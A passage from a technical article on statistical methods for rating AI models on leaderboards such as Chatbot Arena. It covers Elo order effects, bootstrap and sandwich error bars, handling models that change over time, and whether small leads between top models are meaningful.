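| 0.55 | 35 | under 1% | 25% | 37% |
| 0.51 | 7 | about 30% | 45% | 47% |

If K is large, even a model that wins 60% of the time can rank below its weaker opponent because of the order of comparisons. When the better model's true lead is 7 points, a single online ranking at K = 16 places it first only slightly more than half the time.

Another simulation had three models. A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. These are the final ratings:

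| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 16, one order | 1440 | 1481 | 1279 |
| K = 16, average of 100 orders | 1460 | 1453 | 1287 |
| K = 1, one order | 1438 | 1455 | 1307 |
| K = 1, average of 100 orders | 1434 | 1454 | 1312 |

At K = 16, B finished 41 points ahead of the slightly stronger A under one order of comparisons. Averaged over 100 orders, A led by 7 points, as a 51% win rate implies.

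At K = 1, B stayed 20 points ahead of A even after averaging. More reshuffling wouldn't have helped, because the ratings hadn't had time to reach the right values. B gains points quickly by beating C, while A can gain them only from B. Even if every result arrived at exactly its expected rate, 1,000 comparisons per pair at K = 1 would leave B about 15 points ahead. Boubdir and colleagues present B's lead as a failure of transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C, but any list of numerical ratings is transitive.

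The researchers then used human judgments on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-t5-xxl beat the smaller Flan-t5-xl in 64% of comparisons, and their ranking stayed consistent across comparison orders and values of K. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b in only 51%, and the ranking of those two models was volatile with a single order but became stable with 100 orders and a fairly small K.

A stable ranking of the two Dolly models can still be wrong. With at most 400 comparisons, a 51% win rate has a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either model being better.

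### Reshuffling and the bootstrap

Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 reshuffles of the comparisons. This works well against noise from the order of comparisons, provided K is large enough for the ratings to converge. It can't reduce sampling error, which comes from having seen these particular results and not others.

In the three-model simulation, the averaged ratings of A and B at K = 16 had standard errors of 2.9 and 3.3 points. These measure how much the averages would change with another 100 shuffles of the same results. If A won 510 of its 1,000 comparisons with B, it wins 510 in every reshuffle, but a new set of 1,000 comparisons might give it 495 wins or 530. If A's true chance of beating B is 0.51, B would win more comparisons than A in about one set out of four, and reshuffling the results would not reveal the mistake.

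To estimate sampling error, a bootstrap draws 1,000 comparisons at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the ratings from this sample and repeats the process many times. The number of wins varies from sample to sample about as much as it would in new data, so the spread of the resulting ratings is the estimate.

The table applies the near-even formulas to the gap between two closely matched models after 1,000 comparisons, at K = 16.

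| Method | Reported error (points) | Actual standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online Elo, one order | None | 53 |
| Average of 100 orders, with the standard error of that average | 5 | 12 |
| Average of 10,000 orders, with the standard error of that average | 0.5 | 11 |
| Average of 1,000 orders, with the spread of single orders | 52 | 11 |
| Batch fit, with a bootstrap | 11 | 11 |

Reshuffling can therefore understate or overstate the uncertainty in a rating. The standard error of the average across shuffles is too small, and running more shuffles shrinks it further. The spread of ratings from single orders is far too large, because it measures the noise in a rating from one order, while the reported rating is now the average.

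The bootstrap spread also depends on the rating method. Bootstrapping online Elo in one fixed order gives a spread of about 53 points, which is a fair estimate of that rating's error. Using that spread as the error bar for an averaged or batch rating would make the rating look several times less precise than it is.

### Chatbot Arena's change of method

In its first months, Chatbot Arena's ratings varied considerably under the classic online Elo algorithm, according to its December 2023 update. The team looked for a K that would keep scores stable and still let new models rise quickly, but any constant K trades one against the other. It settled on running Elo over 1,000 permutations of the votes, which gave consistent scores. The team also used the spread across permutations as its confidence intervals, which it later recognised were "too wide".

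The intervals were also faulty because, under the variance formula, the spread between orders depends mainly on K and hardly at all on the number of votes once the ratings have converged. In the December table, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had 15,974 votes and OpenHermes-2.5 had 1,180. For evenly matched battles without ties, a batch fit would give them standard errors of about 3 and 10 points respectively, while permutations at a single K would give them nearly the same spread.

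By then the site had collected more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. Because the team had the full vote history and the models were mostly static, it switched to a batch Bradley-Terry fit. Hosted models could still change without notice, so the team began to rate dated versions of them separately. It computed error bars by bootstrapping the votes and repeating the fit, and models with few votes now had visibly wider intervals than the others.

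The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, as expected if 1,000 permutations had already removed the order noise. The evidence for greater stability was a pair of charts comparing the intervals. The update included no test of whether the batch scores predicted new votes better than the averaged ones, and they probably would not have. The main gains from the change were error bars that reflected the number of votes and a score that didn't require 1,000 passes through the data.

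Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, has kept an online version of its score for other uses. RedTeam Arena, a game in which people try to make models produce forbidden phrases, uses it to rate models, phrases and players together. Players can improve with practice, so giving recent results more weight has some value there.

### Replacing the update and modelling the voters

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of instability in arena rankings, the order of the votes and differences between voters. Its first method, m-ELO, addresses the effect of order by replacing the online update with maximum likelihood estimation, which is the same as the batch Bradley-Terry fit.

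The second method, am-ELO, also estimates an ability $\theta_k$ for each annotator $k$, meaning each person who votes. The chance that this person prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}$$

A large $\theta_k$ means the person's votes follow the overall ranking closely. A value of zero means the votes are unrelated to the ranking, and a negative value means the person tends to prefer models that everyone else ranks lower. Adjusting for this gives careful voters more influence.

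Reversing the sign of every rating and every ability in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well. When the researchers ran the fit from five random starting points without correcting for this, two runs apparently produced one order and three produced the opposite. am-ELO therefore requires the abilities to add up to one, which amounts to assuming that most people vote sensibly.

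The test data came from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations recorded between April and June 2023. Estimating an annotator's ability takes many votes, so Liu and colleagues kept only annotators with at least 50. That left 4,321 votes, or 13% of the original data, from 42 annotators on 20 models.

| Method | Mean squared error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Online Elo, averaged over 1,000 shuffles | 0.1238 | 0.7492 |
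| m-ELO | 0.1234 | 0.7503 |
| am-ELO | 0.1208 | 0.7581 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher win probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. Maximum likelihood hardly improved on Elo, because the Elo baseline was already an average over 1,000 orders. This agrees with Chatbot Arena's experience. Nearly all of the small gain, a drop of about 2% in mean squared error, came from modelling the annotators.

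The methods ranked some closely matched models differently. Averaged Elo ranked Koala-13b above Vicuna-7b, while both maximum likelihood methods reversed that order. Liu and colleagues argue that Elo gave Koala too much credit for beating weak opponents. They may be right, but the models averaged only about 430 comparisons each, which implies a standard error of roughly 17 points per rating even under a batch fit, so there may not be enough data to tell which of the two was better.

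am-ELO's advantage was much larger in simulations with bad voters. The researchers altered the votes of up to half the annotators, for example by reversing every win and loss, and checked how far the ranking changed. In three of the four kinds of corruption, am-ELO cut the inconsistency to about 30% of the level under Elo or m-ELO. The fourth kind turned all of a person's votes into ties, which hardly affected any method's ranking. Treating everyone with a negative ability as unreliable identified the corrupted annotators with an F1 score of about 90%.

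m-ELO was as vulnerable to corrupted votes as Elo, since removing order dependence does nothing about bad data. The simulated voters were also easy to detect, because each one behaved badly in every vote. Someone who votes honestly most of the time and dishonestly for one favoured model would be harder to catch with a single ability score.

### Online Elo in 2026

Online Elo remains common in research evaluations, usually with some protection against order effects. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked nine language models by the jokes they wrote, using 10,800 judgments on one benchmark and 14,400 on another. Its main ranking is a batch Bradley-Terry fit with bootstrap intervals. It also reports "Stable Elo", which uses K = 32 and averages the ratings over ten shuffles of the judgments.

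The paper also reports the effect of order alone. Across shuffles of the 10,800 judgments, a model's final rating had a standard deviation of 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at most. The formula predicts about 50 points for nine models at K = 32. The actual rating updates may have been smaller than K = 32 implies, because the paper calls 32 the "maximum" factor, and one win in its sample log added 7 points rather than the roughly 12 that K = 32 would give.

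The order effect is small compared with the gap of more than 200 points between the top and bottom models, as Ajayi and Mitra argue, but some neighbours are only 15 to 25 points apart. Averaging ten shuffles with a standard deviation of 30 points still leaves a standard error of about 9 points in each rating. On the larger benchmark, the batch fit put Gemini 2.5 Pro (1024) above GPT OSS 120B (1010), while Stable Elo put them in the opposite order, at 1009 and 1017. HumorGen-7B's Stable Elo of 1123 was above its batch confidence interval of 1084 to 1110. Once all the judgments have been collected, the batch rating is the better one to use.

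In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used online Elo with K = 32 to rate descriptions of people, with language models judging which person was morally better. Ten models made 29,134 choices in total. Each model had its own ratings for 229 single acts and 160 pairs of acts, so each item was compared only about 15 times per model.

With so few comparisons, slow convergence is a bigger concern than the order of an item's own results. By the near-even formula, after 15 games at K = 32, about half the gap remains between an item's starting rating of 1000 and the rating it is converging to. All 15 results still count, and the first has about half the weight of the last. But opponents also start at 1000, so an early win over a very strong item adds no more points than a win over an average one.

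Zhang and colleagues estimated their error bars by resampling the choices 2,000 times and replaying them in the original order. This captures sampling error, including the extra noise from giving late results more weight, but not the effect of using a different order. For the pairs of acts, all ten models judged the same comparisons in the same order, so they share any error caused by the schedule. The study found that the models tended to depart in similar ways from simply adding up the acts, with an average correlation of 0.565. Part of that agreement could come from the shared schedule. Replaying each model's choices in several random orders, or fitting them all at once, would help show how much.

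Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had five judge models compare summaries of researchers' expertise. They followed the advice in *Elo Uncovered* and averaged over several comparison orders, but gave K only as "typically 4 - 32" and didn't report the number of orders. Judging every pair in both presentation orders with five models takes $5n(n-1)$ judgments for $n$ summaries, or 150 for six. K matters a great deal at that size, because after 50 judgments per summary, about 75% of a starting error remains at K = 4 and 10% at K = 32.

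Other projects warn about order effects or avoid them. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* includes online Elo in its software and notes that the final ratings can depend on match order. Its version of Glicko treats all comparisons on one attempt at a question as simultaneous, so only the order of the attempts can matter. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes Elo's sensitivity to order and takes its final ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit. *PsychePass* (2026), which rates language models as therapists, calls its scores Elo ratings but computes them by maximum likelihood.

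Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play ten different games, also refits a batch Bradley-Terry model as new results arrive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with sites such as Lichess, whose rating systems follow human players as they improve or decline. Game Arena pins each model to a fixed version. If the software around a model changes, the new combination is ranked as a separate competitor.

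## Rating AI systems that change over time

A frozen model's strength is fixed, so it makes sense to rate it by fitting all its results together. Other AI systems improve with training, or their developers alter them. Even a frozen model's rating can move if the prompts or the voters change. The best way to rate a system depends on which of these is happening.

| Situation | What happens to the strength | Who knows when |
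|---|---|---|
| A new model enters the pool | Stays fixed | Everyone |
| A company updates a hosted model under the same name | Jumps | Often only the company |
| A developer rates successive checkpoints (saved copies) from training | Fixed for each copy, usually higher for the next | The developer |
| An agent on a continuing ladder learns, or its owner resubmits it | Creeps or jumps | The owner |

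A new model's rating should move quickly at first and then settle, even though the model's strength is fixed. *RoboPhD* (2026), a system that evolves AI agents for turning questions into database queries, uses Elo with K = 32 and lets agents join at any time, with the rationale that persistent ratings keep comparisons fair. But each round compares only three agents, which gives each agent two results. By the near-even formula, a rating that starts 200 points from an agent's true strength is still about 80 points off after ten rounds because of lag, even if the agent never changes.

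### A hosted model that changed under the same name

In the best-documented example, OpenAI's GPT-4 service switched automatically from its March version (0314) to its June version (0613) on June 27, 2023. *Chatbot Arena* had pooled the votes for both as "GPT-4". When it separated them in December, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152.

The team offered three possible explanations: voters or their prompts might have changed after June, the March version had never faced the newer models, or people might really have preferred it. The team put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, and its win rates stayed about as high as before. With that many votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 11 points, small enough to detect a drop of 49. The result suggests a real difference between the versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo went through a similar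 update without losing points (1106 before, 1112 after), so newer versions did not always get lower ratings on the site.

Unannounced changes are still common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages that were large compared with the endpoint's usual variation.

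The test detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while 34 affected models with openly published weights. Published weights stay the same, but a provider can still change the software, numerical precision or instructions the model runs with. The test can't show whether a change affected quality. In one case the provider had probably changed only how the model's output was split into tokens.

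### When the voters or prompts change

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing fixed model versions. Voters could choose a winner, a tie, or "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The rise was similar when tracking the same voters over time, so changes in who voted can't fully explain it. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

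Tracking only how often people rejected each model's answers would have made unchanged models appear to be getting worse. Comparative ratings are safer, but they can still be affected if "both are bad" votes are counted as ties, as they are in Chen and colleagues' ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the size of the fall in 2024. The stronger model's average score drops from 0.62 to 0.59, and the fitted gap shrinks from 82 points to 65, although neither model has changed.

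A change in the mix of prompts can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose a frozen model beats its rival on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of other prompts. If coding grows from 20% to 50% of the mix, the model goes from 14 Elo points behind to 17 ahead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated such a shift and found that Bradley-Terry rankings became unreliable when some models were retired before it. If every model stayed in the comparisons, the ranking would probably remain reliable, because all of them would be tested on the new mix.

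Frozen reference models help separate these explanations. If a hosted model starts doing better against the frozen models while their results against one another stay the same, the hosted model has probably changed. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to correct the "both are bad" votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

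### A 50-point gain after 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a hosted model plays 10,000 comparisons against frozen, well-measured opponents of about its own strength. The company then updates the model without changing its name, making it 50 Elo points stronger, roughly the gap between the two GPT-4 versions. The updated model then plays another 10,000 comparisons against the same opponents.

The model wins 50% of its comparisons before the update and 57.1% afterwards. A batch fit that treats all 20,000 comparisons as results from one unchanging model uses the average win rate, 53.6%, and puts the model 25 points above its old strength. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about +20 to +30, which excludes both the old strength and the new one. The interval is accurate for the model's average strength over the whole period, but anyone choosing a model today needs to know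 its current strength.

Online Elo at K = 4 closes all but 3 points of the gap within 500 comparisons and nearly all of it within 1,000. But it gives no error estimate. Its rating also keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 19 points, so its typical error at the end is not much smaller than the batch fit's 25 points.

A filter like Glicko's can follow the change in strength and estimate the error in its rating. With drift of 2 points per comparison, it makes almost the same updates as Elo at K = 4 and gives a standard deviation of 26 points. The resulting 95% interval, about ±52 points, is wide but includes the new strength.

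A batch rating based on many comparisons will have a small error bar even if the model changed while they were being collected. Comparing the two halves of the data would reveal the change here, since the win rate rose by 7.1 percentage points between them and the standard error of that difference is 0.7 points.

### Separate ratings for separate versions

If the update's date is public, the batch fit can rate the two versions as different models. Each then has 10,000 comparisons and an interval of about ±7 points. LMArena does this with dated names such as "chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326". But the new version starts with no evidence, so after its first 100 comparisons its interval is still about ±68 points, even if the update hardly changed anything.

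Developers who rate training checkpoints can use the previous checkpoint's rating as a starting point for the next. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Each new version played 750 games, mostly against agents of similar skill from a pool of 83 frozen reference agents. The system updated only the new version's TrueSkill rating, which started at the previous version's mean. The drift setting was zero, which is right for a version that doesn't change during its 750 games.

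TrueSkill's formulas give a standard error of about 0.3 points after 750 nearly even games, but training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points. A precise rating of one run therefore isn't enough to show that a new training method is better by a point or two.

Changes to Dota 2 also inflated the ratings of newer agents. OpenAI upgraded the old reference agents to run on the latest version of the game, but those agents had trained on earlier versions. Newer agents had an advantage because they had trained on the version used for the test.

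To pass, each new version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had to win 55% of 400 games against the previous best version, equivalent to a lead of 35 Elo points (Wise, 2021, *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*). A version that was no stronger would pass only about 3% of the time, but one that was 35 points stronger would fail about half the time.

Wise also warns against putting a match of that size into Elo's formula as a single update. If a player rated 1250 wins 65% of 400 games against an equally rated opponent, its rating should rise to about 1358. With a K of 116, classic Elo raises it to 8210, because the formula calculates the expected score for all 400 games from the old rating. Calculating it from the new rating instead gives 1356.

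On continuing ladders, the organisers decide what happens to a rating when an agent's owner submits a new version. *The Design and Implementation of Modern Online Programming Competitions* (2017) describes the Halite programming contest, where users could update their bots at any time and TrueSkill ranked the entrants. Kaggle also used TrueSkill to rank agents in the third season of the Lux AI Challenge, according to NeurIPS. Keeping the old $\sigma$ after a major update may make the rating respond too slowly, while resetting everything discards evidence that may still be useful.

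Under the *Ranking Protocol* for Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a chess variant in which players can't see their opponents' pieces, each new version of a system is rated from scratch and the old versions leave the leaderboard. The published rating is the estimated Elo minus 0.2 times a confidence bound, so if the estimate stays the same, the rating rises by about 20 points between 10 and 100 games and by another 20 with further games. A new version as strong as a well-tested old one would therefore reappear up to 40 points lower. This discourages owners from submitting trivial updates, but it also penalises small improvements.

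### Using recent results when the date is unknown

When nobody outside the company knows when a model was updated, a batch fit can drop all but the most recent comparisons, or it can give older ones less weight. A common choice is to weight each comparison by $e^{-a/T}$, where $a$ is the number of comparisons made since. If the model's strength is steady, the resulting rating is about as precise as one from an unweighted fit to $2T$ comparisons.

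The table applies both methods to the model that gained 50 points.

| Method | Standard error if strength is steady | Gap left after 500 comparisons | After 1,000 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 comparisons | 11 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Last 5,000 comparisons | 5 | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| Discounting, $T$ = 500 | 11 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Discounting, $T$ = 2,500 | 5 | 41 | 33 | 15 |
| Online Elo, K = 4 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

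Elo with a constant K is roughly a discounted fit, with $T$ equal to its time constant of 174 comparisons. A discounted batch fit has the same tradeoff between speed and noise, but it can also provide a standard error. That standard error covers only random variation in the results, so it will be too small for a while after a system is updated.

Applying either method to every model wastes evidence about the frozen ones. Whoever maintains the ranking could instead discount only the comparisons that involve models likely to change. But if the prompts are changing too, old results between frozen models also become less relevant. Removing them leaves retired models without a current rating, while keeping them mixes results from different sets of prompts.

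Dynamic Bradley-Terry models, such as Whole-History Rating, instead let each model's strength vary from one period to the next. One version finds the strengths that maximise

$$\sum \ell - \sum_{i,t}\frac{(\theta_{i,t+1}-\theta_{i,t})^2}{2c^2}$$

The first sum is the log-likelihood of all the results. The second penalizes changes between periods, and a smaller $c$ makes the penalty larger. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites work on dynamic models for sports tournaments and on nonparametric versions, which don't assume a particular pattern of change.

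These models have many more quantities to estimate. The log that Chen and colleagues used covers 129 AI models over 68 weeks, so estimating a separate strength for each one every week could require up to 8,772 strengths. The penalty also spreads a sudden jump over the surrounding weeks, so part of a hosted model's gain would appear before the company released the update.

### How much drift to allow

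A filter avoids refitting the whole history, but someone has to set its drift. The table shows how a filter would respond to the same 50-point gain under five drift settings. The second column gives the interval just before the update, and the last shows how long the interval takes, on average, to include the new strength.

| Drift per comparison (points) | 95% interval before the update | Gap left after 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons until the interval includes the new strength |
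|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±7 | 45 | About 530,000 |
| 0.1 | ±12 | 37 | About 5,100 |
| 0.5 | ±26 | 12 | About 460 |
| 2 | ±52 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | ±103 | 0 | 0 |

With zero drift, the filter's interval narrows with every comparison, so after the update its estimate is wrong and its interval is very narrow. Duffield and colleagues consider this collapse of uncertainty unrealistic in many practical settings. With a drift of 8 points, the estimate catches up almost immediately, but the interval is 15 times wider than necessary for a model that hasn't changed.

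The rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, 0.86 changes a year, gives a rough estimate of drift for hosted models. If each change moved a model's strength up or down by 50 points, the typical drift would be about 46 points a year. For a model with 10,000 comparisons a year, that is equivalent to random steps of about 0.5 points per comparison. The true figure is probably lower, since many of the changes may have had little effect on quality.

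Hosted models seem to change in occasional jumps, though, and a constant drift setting handles those badly because it makes the interval too wide between updates and too narrow just after a large one. If the operator knows that a model has changed, it is better to keep drift at zero and increase the variance once. Adding a standard deviation of 50 points at the time of the update would reduce the gap to 2 points after 1,000 comparisons, with an interval of ±21. Chauvin and colleagues' test could alert the operator to changes for about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices. It works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

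The drift can also be estimated from past results. Duffield and colleagues start with a guess, use smoothing to estimate how much each player's strength changed over time, set the drift to match those changes, and repeat. Using a single setting for every model would work poorly for an AI ranking. If 80% of the models are frozen, the estimated variance of the drift would be only about a fifth of the right value for the others. The intervals would be too wide for the frozen models and too narrow for the changing ones. Pinned versions should have little or no drift, and names that can point to different models should have their own setting.

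Drift for hosted models should also depend on elapsed time, because companies release updates whether or not anyone is voting. TrueSkill Through Time's *Causal model* adds uncertainty after each time step. If a filter added it after each comparison instead, a model with 5,000 votes a week would accumulate 100 times as much drift variance as one with 50 votes a week, even if both were equally likely to change.

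## What confidence intervals say about rank on AI leaderboards

A batch fit can provide the error bar that online Elo lacks. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models from 9.2 million votes, and its full table gave a ± figure with each score (Arena, 2026). But most readers want to know which of two models is better, and an error bar on a single score shows that only indirectly.

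### From votes to scores

The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* describes a Bradley-Terry fit with weights. It chooses the strengths that minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell(H_t, p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{P(A_t)}$$

Here $A_t$ is the pair of models in battle $t$, $P(A_t)$ is the chance that the site picks that pair, $H_t$ is the result, $p_t$ is the rating model's prediction and $\ell$ is the log loss for one battle. Dividing by $P(A_t)$ gives every pair the same total weight, however often the two models meet.

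These weights help because the Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. If it were exactly right, they would only add noise. An AI model may do better against some opponents than any single rating can reflect, and without weights its score would then depend on how often the site happened to pair it with them. But weighting can make the score much less precise. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, both well measured and about equally strong. Giving the two opponents equal weight makes the 1,000 battles only as informative as 360 evenly divided ones. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, and its intervals became wider.

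The fit also adjusts for some influences on voters. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, added terms for an answer's length and for how many headers, bold passages and list items it contains. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. It found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so it added a term for each bias.

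### Bootstrap and sandwich errors

One way to get an error bar is to bootstrap the votes, refitting all the strengths to each resample. *Chatbot Arena* uses the pivot bootstrap, which estimates the fit's errors from the resampled scores and subtracts them from the original score. Suppose a model scores 1500 and the middle 95% of its resampled scores run from 1492 to 1512. Those scores differ from the original by −8 to +12. If the original fit's error falls in the same range, the true score lies between 1500 − 12 = 1488 and 1500 + 8 = 1508.

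The sandwich method reaches a similar answer from a single fit. For each battle, let $x_t$ be a list with +1 for one model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for everyone else. Fix one model's strength, since only gaps matter, and compute

$$A = \sum_t w_t\,p_t(1-p_t)\,x_tx_t^\top, \qquad B = \sum_t w_t^2\,(H_t-p_t)^2\,x_tx_t^\top, \qquad V = A^{-1}BA^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ measures how sharply the total loss curves around the best fit, and $B$ measures how much the slope of the loss varies because of chance in the votes. $V$ combines them by placing $B$ between two copies of $A^{-1}$, which is why it is called a sandwich estimator. A model's standard error in rating points is $s$ times the square root of its diagonal entry in $V$.

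With equal weights and a correct Bradley-Terry model, $(H_t-p_t)^2$ averages $p_t(1-p_t)$, so $B$ is about equal to $A$ and $V$ reduces to the usual formula based on curvature alone. If the model is wrong, no true set of Bradley-Terry strengths exists, but the sandwich remains valid in large samples as a measure of error around the best-fitting strengths. It also accounts for ties. If a quarter of the votes between equal models are ties, each scored as half a win, those votes add nothing to $B$ and the standard error is 13% lower than it would be without ties.

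*Chatbot Arena* compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals by replaying 213,576 votes. The sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and slightly narrower in large ones, so the researchers chose them. Arena nevertheless kept using the bootstrap on its public leaderboard until July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form calculation of the sandwich type. It found that the new intervals closely matched the old ones and required a fraction of the computation.

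LMArena's open-source package also uses the closed-form method. Its sample output gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a variance of 10.85 and an interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, which is half the interval's width. So each interval is an ordinary 95% interval for one model and is not adjusted for the hundreds of other models on the list.

### Is the leader really ahead?

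In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ±5. Second in IT之家's table was Claude Opus 4.6 (High), at 1505 ±4 from 72,099 votes. Dividing the ± figures by 1.96 gives standard errors of 2.55 and 2.04 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{2.55^2+2.04^2} \approx 3.27$$

The 2-point lead is 0.61 standard errors, so there is about a 73% chance that Fable 5 is truly ahead. Even if the lead is exactly right, Fable 5 would win only 50.3% of comparisons.

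Rounding alone matters when the lead is this small. Also in September, Arena's own page listed the two models at 1506 and 1505, and a 1-point lead lowers the chance that the higher-rated model is really ahead to 62%. By mid-November, Fable 5 had gained another 18,000 votes and Opus 4.6 another 12,000. Arena listed them at 1504 ±4 and 1503 ±3, which gives a 65% chance.

Newer models had overtaken both by then. Gemini 4 Carbon (High) was first at 1526 ±10 from 4,273 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon (High) was second at 1522 ±5 from 20,779 votes. These ratings give Carbon about a 76% chance of being the better model. A week later, Arena's overview page showed Carbon 7 points ahead, with no error bar. If the margins of error were still about the same, the 95% interval for that gap was 7 ±11 points.

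### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose two closely matched models meet each other $n$ times, with no ties. The share of wins has a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Near even odds, a small change in that share changes the estimated gap by $4s$ times as many points, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{4s}{2\sqrt n} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt n} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt n}$$

A 95% interval excludes zero when the observed gap $g$ is more than 1.96 standard errors, or when $n$ exceeds about $(681/g)^2$.

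| Gap (points) | Stronger model's share of wins | Votes for an observed gap of this size to exclude zero | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |

The figures in the last column are about twice those in the column before it because the observed gap can be smaller than the true gap by chance. If the true gap is 10 points, 4,600 votes would produce a clear result only about half the time.

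The table counts direct votes between the two models. On a leaderboard, most of the evidence comes from their battles with other models. Even if those opponents' strengths were known exactly, each model would need twice as many votes as the table shows, for a combined total of four times as many. For a 2-point lead, each model would need about 232,000 votes, more than any model near the top has.

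Arena's intervals are also wider than this formula implies. Fable 5 had 34,368 votes on the version of the November leaderboard that leaves out ties. The formula gives ±3.7 points, but Arena reports ±5. Uneven matches, the weights and errors in opponents' strengths probably account for much of the difference.

Choosing pairs of models strategically saves few votes. *Chatbot Arena* tested a rule that favours the pairs whose next vote should narrow a confidence interval most. The rule needed 16,400 votes to estimate the scores to a fixed precision, compared with 17,200 for random pairing.

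### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Chatbot Arena as treating models with overlapping intervals as "statistically indistinguishable". This common reading is too strict a test of whether two models differ. If two models each have an interval of ±5 points, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 10 points, but the interval for the difference excludes zero at 7.1 because independent errors partly cancel.

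In November, for example, Meta's Muse Wonder (Max) scored 1511 ±6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) scored 1503 ±3. Their intervals overlap between 1505 and 1506, but the difference between the scores is 8 ±6.7 points, which gives Muse Wonder about a 99% chance of being ahead if only these two models are compared.

Two models are not necessarily equal when the confidence interval for the difference between their ratings includes zero. In September, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6 was 2 ±6.4 points, so the data were compatible with anything from a 4-point deficit to an 8-point lead. Anyone who wants to treat two models as equal in practice should first decide how small a gap is negligible, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin in either direction.

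All of this assumes independent errors, and errors from a shared fit are not quite independent. The variance of a gap is really

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B) = V_{AA}+V_{BB}-2V_{AB}$$

When two models have faced many of the same opponents, an error in an opponent's estimated strength moves both scores in the same direction. The covariance $V_{AB}$ is then positive, and the gap between the models is more certain than it looks from their separate intervals. Battles between the two models have the opposite effect, because a lucky win raises one score and lowers the other.

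Error bars also depend on the reference point. If a leaderboard fixes one model's score, that model's error bar has zero width and every other score includes the fixed model's noise. In a balanced tournament, this gives the other scores a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Centring all the scores on their average nearly removes the correlation but doesn't change the gaps between models or the true uncertainty in those gaps. For the September leaders, a correlation of 0.5 would raise Fable 5's chance of being ahead from 73% to 80%, and −0.2 would lower it to 71%. The package's sample output lists only each model's own variance, so getting the exact figure requires refitting the data and keeping the full covariance matrix.

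### From intervals to ranks

Until November 2025, the leaderboard showed only an optimistic rank, which was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above the model's own. LMArena acknowledged that this favoured models with wide intervals. For example, in the September scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) both scored 1494, but Opus had an interval of ±4 from 61,238 votes and Gemini had ±9 from 5,125. Under the old rule, Gemini would have tied for first despite having less evidence, and Opus would have been third.

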